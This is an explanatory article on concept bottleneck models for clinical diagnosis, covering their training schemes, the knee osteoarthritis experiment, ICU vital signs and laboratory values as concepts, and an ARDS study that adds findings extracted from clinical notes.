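# Concept bottleneck models for clinical diagnosis: readable indicators, validation and regulation

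## What is a concept bottleneck model, and how is it trained?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first estimates a short list of properties that people have names for, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. In medicine, the concepts are clinical findings, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray or failing kidneys in an intensive-care patient, and the answer is a diagnosis, a severity grade or a risk. The estimates are called a bottleneck because an X-ray may have a quarter of a million pixels, but those pixels can influence the diagnosis only through perhaps ten numbers.

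Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The idea dates back to at least 2009, when computer-vision researchers were using named attributes to recognise faces and animals. Neural networks that skipped the attributes soon became more accurate, and the approach survived mainly in settings with very few training examples. Interest has since revived strongly. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, two of them from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of these works deal only with images, so the literature on blood tests and vital signs is much smaller.

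### Diagnoses without findings

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable settings. During training, a computer adjusts these settings until the outputs match known answers. Medical networks are usually "end-to-end", which means they turn pixels or laboratory values into a diagnosis through intermediate numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. If such a network outputs "severe arthritis" with high confidence, a radiologist who disagrees cannot tell from that output whether a narrow joint space, a bone spur or a smudge on the film led to the diagnosis.

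The common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the output of a trained model. The explanation is usually a heatmap laid over the image or, for tables of clinical data, a score for each input. But the method can misdescribe the model, and a wrong explanation can look as sensible as a right one.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked this directly on chest X-rays, using vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. They divided each X-ray into a grid, usually of 256 patches, hid the patches one at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. This gave them a map of the regions that drove the answer, which they compared with the heatmap. On the main dataset, the correlation between the two maps was slightly negative for three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and for the general-purpose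 Qwen3-VL. On a second dataset, it was close to zero for MedGemma. The correlation was positive for another model, LLaVA-RAD, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so it hardly used the image and there was little for a heatmap to explain.

Two ordinary X-ray classifiers, which output only a diagnosis, did pass the same researchers' checks on whether heatmaps fall on the abnormality. So some heatmaps are informative, but a clinician looking at one can't tell whether it is one of them.

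A heatmap can mislead even when it highlights the right spot. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI, with and without an extra training goal meant to make its heatmaps more consistent. The hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases with the extra goal and 27% without it. They also tested faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted regions affect the network's output. Faithfulness improved on one test, got worse on another and stayed the same on a third, so the heatmaps had not clearly become more faithful.

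For tabular data, the usual tools are SHAP and LIME, which score each input for its part in a single prediction. LIME generates many slight variations of the patient's data, runs the model on them, and fits a much simpler model to the results. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that a different random draw of variations can produce a different explanation for the same patient, and that the simpler model may misrepresent a sharply non-linear one. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found a related effect in 120 cases, where many explanations changed although the prediction did not. Sorting numerical inputs into three bins moved about 5% of the total SHAP score from some inputs to others. This was enough to reorder the middle of the ranking, but the top few inputs kept their places, so the change matters less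 to a reader who only wants the main factors.

*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three models on lung CT scans and found that their diagnoses correlated above 0.99, while their LIME explanations correlated below 0.26. The paper interprets this to mean that the models relied on different parts of the scan. LIME's instability could also explain some of the disagreement, and the study used no second method that could separate the two causes.

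A concept bottleneck model avoids this difficulty because it computes the diagnosis from the findings it displays, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. The benefit is limited to the step from findings to diagnosis. How the model estimates a finding such as "bone spur" from the pixels remains as obscure as in any other network.

### From raw data to concepts to diagnosis

In symbols, the whole model is

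y = f(g(x))

Here x is the patient's raw data, such as an image or a set of measurements. The concept predictor g turns x into a list of k concept estimates, written ĉ. The label predictor f turns those estimates into ŷ, an estimate of the true diagnosis or risk y. Some papers swap the letters f and g, which matters when comparing formulas.

The concept predictor is typically a large network because reading an X-ray is hard, but the label predictor can be very small. In most of the works Knab and colleagues surveyed, it is linear, meaning it multiplies each concept estimate by a weight and adds up the results.

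The patient and model in this example are invented. A woman in intensive care has a heart rate of 118 beats per minute, a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg, a blood lactate of 3.8 mmol/L and a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. Her blood pressure is low. Her lactate is high, which can mean that her tissues are short of oxygen, and her raised creatinine suggests that her kidneys are filtering poorly. The model predicts whether she has sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Its concept predictor estimates three concepts from her data, and its label predictor weights them as follows.

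| Concept | Estimate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory failure | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Kidney dysfunction | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Infection | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| Intercept (a fixed starting value) | | | −3.50 |
| **Total (the logit)** | | | **−0.45** |

The total, called a logit, can be any number, so a standard formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The probability of sepsis is 1 / (1 + e^0.45), or 0.39.

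A standard network might also have output 0.39, but without any concept estimates to inspect. Here a doctor can see that the model rates the circulation and the kidneys as failing and that the low infection estimate is holding the probability down. If she knows of a positive blood culture, she can dispute that estimate, or replace it and recompute the diagnosis, which is called concept correction. She cannot see why the concept predictor estimated infection at 0.3.

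Two other designs that use concepts are easy to confuse with a concept bottleneck model. A multi-task network estimates the concepts and the diagnosis side by side from the same data. It displays findings next to its diagnosis, but changing a finding does not affect the diagnosis, because the network does not compute one from the other. The other design gives the label predictor both the concepts and the raw data. The direct route from the raw data is a side channel. Changing "infection" would then alter the output somewhat, but the original evidence about infection might still reach the diagnosis through the side channel. Koh and colleagues exclude both designs, because their definition requires the data to reach the diagnosis only through the concepts.

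That strictness amounts to assuming that once the concepts are known, the raw data contain nothing more of use for the diagnosis. If the patient's age mattered and no concept reflected it, the label predictor would have no proper way to take age into account. A list with such a gap is called an incomplete concept set. The problems it causes are discussed later, as is whether concepts mean what their names say.

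### Yes/no concepts and probabilities

The invented patient's concepts were probabilities, which researchers call soft concepts. A hard concept is a plain yes or no. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the two by what the label predictor receives when the model is in use. A soft model passes on the probabilities unchanged, while a hard model first rounds them to ones and zeros, usually at a threshold. When concepts are mutually exclusive, as with "no", "mild" and "severe" narrowing, a hard model picks the most likely one.

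The choice can change the prediction substantially. With a threshold of 0.5, the patient's estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 become 1, 1 and 0. The weighted sum is then 1.5 + 1.0 + 0 − 3.5 = −1.0, and the probability of sepsis drops from 0.39 to 0.27. If the infection estimate were 0.49 instead of 0.3, the hard model would still output 0.27. If that estimate then rose to 0.51, the hard model's output would jump to 0.88, while the soft model's would rise only from 0.53 to 0.54.

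Soft concepts look better on this evidence because they preserve uncertainty and avoid an abrupt switch between "no" and "yes" at a threshold. But hard concepts are easier to interpret. A clinician can check "Infection: yes" against the chart, but can't look up whether a probability of 0.3 should have been 0.4. Probabilities also leave room for leakage, which means that a concept estimate carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. Knab and colleagues nevertheless found that continuous values are much more common in the literature.

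"Soft" concept values can be probabilities, raw scores or estimated grades. For yes/no concepts, Koh and colleagues mostly gave the label predictor the raw scores, without converting them to probabilities. When they tried probabilities in a model that identifies birds, its error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that squeezing the scores into a narrow range had made training harder. In their knee model, the concepts were grades of severity, so the label predictor received an estimated grade for each finding.

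### Three ways to train the two stages

Training requires past cases with raw data xᵢ for each patient i and two kinds of label, a diagnosis yᵢ and a set of true concept values cᵢ. To provide the concept values, a clinician usually has to go through the record or image and mark each finding. Nobody needs to supply them once the model is in use.

Training also requires a measure of how wrong the model is, called a loss. A common choice for yes/no questions is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Suppose the invented patient were a training case, and reviewers had marked all three concepts as present and confirmed sepsis. The loss for circulatory failure would be −ln(0.9), or 0.11. The loss for kidney dysfunction would be 0.22, and for infection, to which the model gave a low probability, it would be 1.20. The concept loss L_C is the sum of these, 1.53.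 The diagnosis loss L_Y is −ln(0.39), or 0.94.

Koh and colleagues compared three schemes, which differ in how they combine these two losses.

**Independent training** treats the stages as separate problems:

choose g to minimise Σᵢ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)

choose f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The symbol Σᵢ means "add up over all patients". In the second line, f learns from cᵢ, the concept values that clinicians recorded. Its weights therefore reflect how actual kidney dysfunction and infection relate to sepsis, unaffected by the concept predictor's errors. The drawback is that, in use, f receives estimates such as 0.8 and 0.3 instead of clean human labels, and it wasn't trained on such inputs.

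**Sequential training** removes that mismatch. It trains g in the same way, freezes it, and then trains f on g's output:

choose f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Suppose the concept predictor, g, underestimates the probability of infection and rarely goes above 0.6 even in clear cases. A label predictor trained in sequence, on g's estimates, can compensate by giving infection more weight. Because g is finished before the diagnosis is used in training, fitting the diagnosis cannot change the meaning of the estimates by altering g.

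**Joint training** adjusts both stages at once:

choose f and g to minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) ]

The number λ (lambda) sets how much a concept error counts relative to a diagnostic error. For example, a change to the network's settings might lower the diagnosis loss, summed over all patients, by 10 and raise the concept loss by 50. With λ = 1, the total loss would rise by 40 and the change would be rejected in training, whereas with λ = 0.1 the total would fall by 5 and the change would be accepted. The diagnoses would then be a little better, but the number labelled "infection" would be a worse estimate of infection and might also reflect something else that helps to predict sepsis.

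In joint training, as λ shrinks towards zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the result is a standard network. As λ grows without limit, the concept predictor is trained only to predict the concepts, and the result is the same as sequential training. There is no correct value in between, so Koh and colleagues tried several. Among those that still gave good concept estimates, they kept the one with the best final accuracy, which was 1 for knee X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

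Researchers disagree on the best scheme, and Knab and colleagues found no dominant approach across the field. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says independent training matches concepts most closely to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, and it chooses sequential training as a compromise. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses joint training. For a clinical tool, it is reasonable to start with independent or sequential training, because both train the concept predictor without using the diagnosis, and the reason to build such a model is to show clinicians named concepts. Whether this lowers accuracy has to be tested for each task.

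### The knee X-ray experiment

In the 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues also tested concept bottleneck models on a medical task, grading osteoarthritis (the wearing down of a joint) from knee X-rays. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed people who had the disease in their knees or were at high risk of it. The data covered 4,172 people and had 36,369 data points, each representing one knee at one visit. They split the data by person, so that no one's knees appeared in both training and testing.

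The label was the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe). The concepts were ten findings that radiologists had graded: bone spurs (osteophytes) at four places in the joint, hardening of the bone (sclerosis) at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

The researchers dropped eight other findings in the dataset, including cysts and calcium deposits. Each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, so the concept predictor could not learn it, and including these findings made the final grade less accurate. The researchers also merged grades 0 and 1, leaving a scale from 0 to 3, because the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees. The study's radiologists had graded most of the findings only in participants with at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some visit, and the researchers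 had filled in zeros for everyone else.

The table shows results on held-out test data and includes the paper's second task, identifying bird species from photographs, for comparison. The knee columns give the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight. Lower values are better for both tasks.

| Model | Knee: error in severity grade | Knee: error in concepts | Birds: wrong species |
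|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (by probing) | 17.5% |

On knees, the joint model had an error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for the standard model. This was surprising because, before 2020, researchers usually expected readable concepts to reduce accuracy. The difference of 0.023 was larger than the variation between repeated training runs, but it seems too small to change a patient's treatment.

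The comparison also doesn't show that the bottleneck itself improved anything, because the joint model had ten extra labels for every training X-ray and the standard model had none. Koh and colleagues also trained a multi-task network with the same extra labels but no bottleneck, and its error was 0.425, close to the joint model's. The most likely explanation is that the concept labels produced most of the improvement. The safer conclusion is that, on this task, basing the prediction only on the ten findings did not increase the error. Sequential training had exactly the same error as joint training, so keeping the concepts separate from the diagnosis did not increase it here either.

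With about a quarter of the training data, the sequential model did roughly as well as the standard model did with all of it. That quarter is some 5,300 X-rays, but each has ten concept grades, which adds about 53,000 labels, some of which are the filled-in zeros. The sequential model therefore needs fewer patients and X-rays but more annotation. That can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new patient may mean a new procedure, while a radiologist who is already looking at the film can note a few more findings.

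The researchers also tested whether post-hoc explanation could replace the bottleneck by recovering concepts such as bone spurs from a standard network's internal layers. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts each finding from the activity of those layers. The best probe had an average error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Every finding had been rescaled to the same spread, so always guessing the average would score about 1. The probe therefore recovered some information about the findings, but noticeably less than the bottleneck models did. Better recovery would still not have made the standard network correctable, because knowing which pattern of activity goes along with bone spurs is not enough to alter that pattern without disturbing everything else.

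The knee model's label predictor was a small three-layer network rather than a weighted sum. A radiologist could read the ten estimated findings but could not simply look up how much each one counted towards the grade, the way a doctor could for the invented sepsis patient.

### Why arthritis grading suits the method

Knee grading is close to an ideal case for a concept bottleneck model, because the findings define the grade. The clinical review *Osteoarthritis* defines grade 2 as definite bone spurs with minimal narrowing of the joint space, grade 3 as moderate spurs with definite narrowing and some hardening of the bone, and grade 4 as very large spurs with a severely narrowed or vanished joint space and severe hardening. Radiologists assign the grade by applying a rule to the findings, so the label predictor only has to recover that rule. The assumption that the raw image adds nothing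 beyond the concepts is therefore almost true by definition.

Every bottleneck model did worse than the standard network on the bird task, where the concepts are less closely tied to the label. The 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, help considerably in identifying a species but don't define it. The joint model came closest to the standard network, and it was the only bottleneck model whose training could sacrifice concept accuracy to predict the species better.

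Koh and colleagues also worked out a simplified case that helps to explain the saving in data. They assumed that the concepts depend linearly on the input, that the diagnosis depends linearly on the concepts, and that both carry random noise. They then compared the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck model with that of a standard one, given a very large training set. The ratio of the two is at most

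(k/d × V + W) / (V + W)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, V the noise in the diagnosis and W the noise in the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 input values, V = 1 and W = 0.1, the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the standard model's avoidable error. Raise W to 1, so that the concepts are as noisy as the diagnosis, and the bound loosens to about a half. Real X-ray networks are not linear, so the numbers do not carry over. The lesson about noise probably does: a bottleneck pays when the findings are few and clinicians can grade them reliably.

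A more recent system for the same grading task shows how much that condition matters. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) measured joint space narrowing, bone spurs and hardening on 8,260 knee X-rays and computed the grade from 50 numbers describing them. Agreement with the reference grades was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.84 when the final stage also received features taken directly from the image.

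So a bottleneck greatly reduced performance here, on a task whose findings define the answer, although it had caused no loss in 2020. The labels are probably the reason. Specialists had marked the findings on only 400 to 500 images, and some of the resulting estimates were poor. At one of the four bone-spur sites, agreement with the specialists was 0.10, barely above chance. Irfan and colleagues likewise blame the limits of their 50 numbers, not readability itself. They chose to deploy the version with the image features. It relies heavily on the measured joint space, and when those measurements were deleted it recognised no grade 4 knees. But the image features are a side channel, so its grade no longer rests on the named findings alone.

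## Can heart rate, blood pressure and blood tests serve as concepts?

Blood pressure and creatinine make good concepts in the sense that clinicians understand them, but they are already recorded as numbers with names and units, so a concept predictor has nothing to predict. A bone spur, by contrast, has to be found in the pixels of an X-ray by a radiologist or a concept predictor. For measurements like blood pressure and creatinine, the usefulness of a bottleneck depends on where each concept's value comes from.

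### Measured, derived, inferred and forecast values

| Source of the value | Example | Work for the concept predictor | How a clinician can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Creatinine from a blood test | None | Look at the chart |
| Derived from a raw signal | Heart rate from an ECG | Find the heartbeats in the trace | Count the beats |
| Inferred from many values | Shock | Weigh evidence for a state that no device measures | Examine the patient and judge |
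| Forecast | Blood pressure in six hours | Predict a reading that does not exist yet | Wait |

If every concept is a measured value, the concept predictor g only copies its input, and f(g(x)) is just f(x). When f is a weighted sum, the result is ordinary logistic regression, or a bedside score if the weights are whole-number points. Such a model is easier to check than a concept bottleneck model because it has no opaque first stage, but its success is not evidence that bottlenecks work.

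In one small warning task based on vital signs, the model has little left to learn. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses measurements of heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen saturation at 2,252 time points. It defines five yes/no concepts, each true when one vital sign crosses an undesirable threshold, and an alarm that sounds when at least two concepts are true. The task is semi-synthetic because the measurements are real but the alarm rule is invented. A label predictor can reproduce the rule with a weight of 10 for each breach and an intercept of −15. One breach then gives a logit of −5 and an alarm probability of 0.7%, while two give +5 and 99.3%. The concept set is complete by construction, and a nurse could work out each concept by comparing a measurement with its threshold.

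Brown and colleagues tested something harder, whether a computer could rediscover the five thresholds from the measurements and alarms alone. Their method generated many candidate concepts, discarded those that predicted the alarm poorly, and offered a varied selection of 20. Every version found four of the five concepts but missed blood pressure. So even with a clean rule and five inputs, searching for predictive concepts did not recover all the ones people had in mind.

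Heart rate is a real prediction when the model derives it from the ECG, the electrical trace of the heart. But bedside monitors already do this conversion, so most datasets contain heart rate as a finished number. Prediction models that use waveforms tend to take them as direct inputs. The model in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026), for example, takes the raw ECG alongside summaries of vital signs and blood tests. The trace may contain much more information than heart rate, but the model does not have to express any of it as named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, that waveform would be a side channel, a path to the prediction that bypasses the concepts.

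No device directly measures shock, in which the circulation no longer supplies the tissues with enough oxygen. Doctors infer it from blood pressure, lactate, urine output, the drugs the patient is receiving and other information. *Identification of physiological shock in intensive care units* (2026) identifies shock with a statistical model in which patients switch between hidden states, using the vital signs, laboratory values and medication records of 33,924 patients. A bottleneck can be useful here because the concept of shock adds a judgement that is not in the chart.

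A neural network is also unnecessary if a published rule defines the state. *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare* (2024) describes how the SOFA score grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades. Each grade depends mostly on thresholds. The invented sepsis patient had a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL, worth 2 points for the kidneys, and a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg, worth 1 point for the circulation. *Sepsis Prediction with Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2022) used a public tool that computes the six scores for every hour of a patient's stay. A lookup could therefore have graded two of the three concepts in the invented patient's model, the kidneys and the circulation, leaving only infection to predict.

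Forecasts of test results, such as tomorrow's creatinine, are also useful concepts because nobody can look up the values yet. Clinicians do not have to label them, since the laboratory eventually supplies the true values. However, a doctor who doubts a forecast cannot replace it with a known value before making the decision, only with her own guess.

The model in the 2024 paper on causes and effects forecasts up to 24 hours of measurements, and the published rules then convert them into a SOFA score and a sepsis label. Under the usual research definition, which *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) applies, sepsis begins when SOFA rises by at least 2 points in the window from 48 hours before doctors suspect an infection to 24 hours after. An infection counts as suspected when doctors have ordered both antibiotics and cultures. Because the label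 predictor is a fixed rule, clinicians know how it weighs the kidneys against the lungs and only have to judge whether the forecasts are accurate.

### How hourly readings become readable summaries

A day in intensive care can produce 24 readings of each vital sign, and doctors describe them in phrases such as "pressure falling since noon". In *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) turned phrases like this into formulas. They used the first 24 hours of data from 11,035 patients to predict death in hospital.

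Suppose the invented patient's mean arterial pressure over six hours was 80, 76, missing, 68, 64 and 62 mmHg. The average of the five readings is 70, which sounds tolerable. Two other summaries are more worrying. One is the share of measured hours below a threshold φ:

share below φ = Σₜ Mₜ · 1(Xₜ < φ) / Σₜ Mₜ

Here Xₜ is the reading at hour t, Mₜ is 1 if there was a reading and 0 if not, and 1(·) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true. With φ = 65, the share is 2/5, or 40%. The other summary is the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

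slope = Σₜ (t − t̄)(Xₜ − X̄) / Σₜ (t − t̄)²

In this formula, t̄ is the average time and X̄ is the average reading. Over the five hours with readings, the slope is −64/17.2, so her pressure is falling by about 3.7 mmHg an hour.

*Early Prediction of Multi-Label Care Escalation Triggers in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) uses only three summaries, the mean, minimum and maximum over 24 hours, and acknowledges that these can miss the slope of a patient's creatinine. A rise in creatinine from 1.0 to 2.0 and a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 have the same minimum and maximum and can have the same mean, although the first patient is getting worse and the second is recovering.

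Johnson and colleagues also let the computer choose the thresholds and how many recent hours each summary should cover. A strict threshold makes this difficult. Moving φ from 65.0 to 65.1 usually changes no reading from "above" to "below", so training gets no hint about which way to move it. They therefore replaced the yes/no comparison with a smooth one:

1 / (1 + e^(−(φ − Xₜ)/τ))

If τ is 1 mmHg, a reading of 64 counts as 0.73 of an hour below 65, and a reading of 55 counts as almost a full hour. A smaller τ brings the curve closer to a strict cut-off. The same technique gradually reduces the weight of readings older than the chosen window. The result is still readable, but the threshold is learned to best predict the outcome, and the method does not tie it to a value that clinicians use.

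Their final stage was logistic regression on the summaries and the latest readings. It did about as well as deep networks, which suggests that plain summaries can keep much of the useful information in these records. It predicts directly from measured values and their summaries, with no concepts in between.

### What to do about missing measurements

A nurse may record the heart rate every hour while the laboratory measures creatinine once a day. The gaps are usually filled by carrying the last value forward for a limited time. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), the limit is 4 hours for vital signs, 6 for lactate, 24 for creatinine and 48 for albumin. Johnson and colleagues also carried values forward, and used the population median when a patient had no earlier result. With the median filled in, a patient whose lactate was never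 measured looks the same as one with a typical lactate, so the model needs a separate indicator of which values were measured.

Old values can also lose influence gradually. The model in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) receives a freshness number for each measurement, e^(−δ/6), where δ is the number of hours since the last reading. Freshness halves in 4.2 hours and falls to about 0.02 after a day.

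Missing values also carry information, because doctors order a lactate test when they are worried and staff chart sick patients more often. The 2026 paper on intervention effects gives the example of drug infusions, where each new row in the chart usually restates the current rate. A model that counted every row as a new dose would learn how often nurses write things down instead of what the drug does.

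Some of Johnson and colleagues' summaries are awkward to use as concepts because they describe the staff as much as the patient. They record whether a test was ever done, when it was first done and how often its status changed from missing to measured. These summaries can improve a prediction, but a "kidney function" concept that includes the number of creatinine tests partly measures how worried the doctors were, and it may fail in a hospital that orders blood tests on a fixed schedule.

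### Learned groups of measurements

Johnson and colleagues' approach produces 13 summaries of each variable, so 28 variables yield 364 numbers per patient, too many to read at a bedside. In *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) tried to sort such summaries into a few meaningful groups. They predicted which of 15,552 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would need vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Of these patients, 1,528 needed the drugs. The model used six hours of 28 vital signs and blood tests, plus basic facts such as age and type of admission.

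Each concept was a weighted combination of inputs. The model learned the weights without any labelled concepts, while learning to predict vasopressor use. One penalty pushed small weights to zero, and another discouraged different concepts from using the same inputs. A selection step then rebuilt the concepts from scratch, repeatedly adding the input that most improved the prediction, up to an average of ten inputs per concept.

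Wu and colleagues chose four concepts because models with more concepts predicted vasopressor use about equally well. They then checked the choice by measuring completeness, the share of the full model's accuracy above chance that the concepts preserve. Two concepts preserved 46%, three preserved 67% and four preserved 94%. Adding more, up to eight, preserved at most 96%.

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs the drug above one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the paper's plotted results, the bottleneck model with a limited set of inputs performed about as well as logistic regression with the same selection method. Without the penalties, the bottleneck model outperformed both logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, but Wu and colleagues did not interpret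 its concepts because nothing had kept them readable. A very small version with one or two inputs per concept had an AUC of 0.721. Moving a single input to a different concept lowered this to between 0.585 and 0.635. They took the drop as a sign that the concept definitions were meaningful. It shows that the model depends on its groupings, but changing the connections in almost any trained model will make it less accurate, whether or not its parts make clinical sense.

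An intensivist reviewed the groups and could make sense of some of them. In one model, a concept combined urine output, blood pressure and blood urea nitrogen, which fits kidney function. Another combined lactate and blood oxygen, which suggested sepsis, and a third combined consciousness, heart rate and breathing rate, which suggested general severity. The fourth contained only carbon dioxide in the blood. A second model had similar accuracy, but only two of its four groups resembled groups in the first model. The other two made no immediate sense to the intensivist, including one that combined a measure of blood clotting with breathing rate.

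Several groupings predicted equally well, so the data did not determine the concepts, and people named the groups afterwards by looking for a pattern. Correction is also harder than with labelled concepts. A doctor can remove an odd input from a group, but she can't correct a patient's "kidney function" from 0.7 to 0.4, because the number has no agreed scale. The study is best read as a way to organise a long list of measurements for inspection, and one expert's reading of a few models is weak evidence that the groups are clinical ideas.

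Researchers are still trying to learn concepts from time series without labels. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast the next reading and cut each recording where the forecast failed most. They then clustered the pieces by how each differed from the forecast. A flat stretch after a spike can therefore belong to a different concept from a flat stretch after a calm period. On a dataset of human movement, features based on the forecasts gave 87.7% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for the raw shape of the signal. The concepts are still named only after training, so the intensivist's problem remains.

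### Organ-failure scores and clinical notes in ARDS

Acute respiratory distress syndrome, or ARDS, is a severe lung failure in which inflammation lets fluid leak into both lungs. Hospitals often fail to record it, so it is hard to study from old records. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a model to find past cases in MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records. They selected adults whose blood oxygen had stayed low for about three days despite breathing support. An expert clinician reviewed the records of 1,953 such patients and judged that 1,030 of them had ARDS.

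The basic model had 21 inputs, including blood pressure, creatinine, urine output, oxygenation, drug doses and time on a ventilator. From these it estimated 14 concepts. Twelve were SOFA scores for the lungs, circulation, kidneys and nervous system, each given as the worst value over the stay, the worst value in the first 24 hours and the average. The other two described earlier lung disease as moderate or severe. An extended model added eight yes/no findings that the language model Llama 3 extracted from discharge summaries, X-ray reports and heart scans. These were pneumonia, aspiration (inhaled stomach contents or food), pancreatitis, cardiac arrest, lung injury from a transfusion, shadows on both lungs, heart failure, and an overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS.

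The notes raised accuracy from 69% to 79%, and recall, the share of true ARDS cases that the model found, from 69% to 89%. Other kinds of model gained about as much from the same findings:

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66% | 78% |
| Standard neural network | 69% | 79% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 71% | 79% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 69% | 79% |

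The improvement came from the new information, and the bottleneck neither increased nor reduced it. The organ scores probably did poorly alone because every patient in the study already had failing lungs, and the task was to identify the cause. Fluid from a failing heart can look much like ARDS, and no SOFA score separates the two. The organ scores were therefore an incomplete concept set, and the notes supplied some of the missing information. In one case, the basic model wrongly diagnosed ARDS in a patient with high organ scores, and the extended model corrected the mistake because the notes mentioned heart failure.

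Narain and colleagues also tested both models on 50 unseen patients with a somewhat different ethnic mix, 21 of whom had ARDS. The extended model was 80% accurate, compared with 68% for the basic one. It found 20 of the 21 ARDS cases (95% recall), while the basic model found 12 (57%). The extended model also raised nine false alarms instead of seven. The difference is in the same direction as in the main result, but 50 patients are too few to say how large it is.

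### What the corrections fixed

Narain and colleagues next looked at the patients whom each model had misdiagnosed and changed some of their concepts. They chose the three concepts that had fixed the most errors when changed one at a time, and replaced them with the true value, the average over the training patients, or the median. In one version every other concept stayed as it was. In the other, correlated concepts moved as well:

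new cⱼ = cⱼ + (correlation between j and k) × (change in cₖ)

If a correction raises the worst lung score by 0.5, and the average lung score has a correlation of 0.8 with the worst score, the average rises by 0.4. This makes sense in principle, because a patient whose worst score was too low probably has an average that is too low as well.

| Model and replacement value | Missed ARDS fixed, three concepts changed | Missed ARDS fixed, correlated concepts too | False ARDS fixed, three concepts changed | False ARDS fixed, correlated concepts too |
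|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, true value | 24 of 77 | 38 of 77 | 40 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| Basic, average | 26 of 77 | 26 of 77 | 40 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| Basic, median | 24 of 77 | 30 of 77 | 40 of 46 | 43 of 46 |
| With notes, true value | 18 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 45 of 55 | 55 of 55 |
| With notes, average | 17 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 10 of 55 | 31 of 55 |
| With notes, median | 17 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 10 of 55 | 35 of 55 |

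Moving correlated concepts fixed at least as many errors in every row, and sometimes far more. In total, missed cases fell from 77 to 22 with the notes, but false diagnoses rose from 46 to 55.

In the basic model, however, when only three concepts changed, the average patient's values fixed 26 missed cases, two more than the true values did, and each fixed 40 false diagnoses. An average contains no information about the individual patient, so the corrections probably worked by removing a misleading number rather than by supplying the right one. The true values clearly helped more when correlated concepts changed too, fixing 38 of the basic model's missed cases against 26 for the average. In the extended model, they helped more even when only three concepts changed, fixing 45 false diagnoses against 10.

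Narain and colleagues changed concepts only for misdiagnosed patients, so accuracy could not fall. The same changes might have made some correct diagnoses wrong if applied to the other patients. A doctor also could not repeat this exercise, because she doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong.

### How circular is the ARDS result?

MIMIC-IV already includes tables of SOFA organ scores, so the network did not need to predict them. Narain and colleagues took their concept labels from those tables, and their inputs were largely the measurements used to compute the scores. The network therefore learned to approximate a published lookup rule, with errors that the rule would not have made. The researchers dropped some inputs because they were missing so often, including the worst creatinine value, so the network had to estimate some kidney scores from other data. A simpler design would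 have passed the recorded scores straight to the label predictor, making the model an ordinary regression on measured values and note findings.

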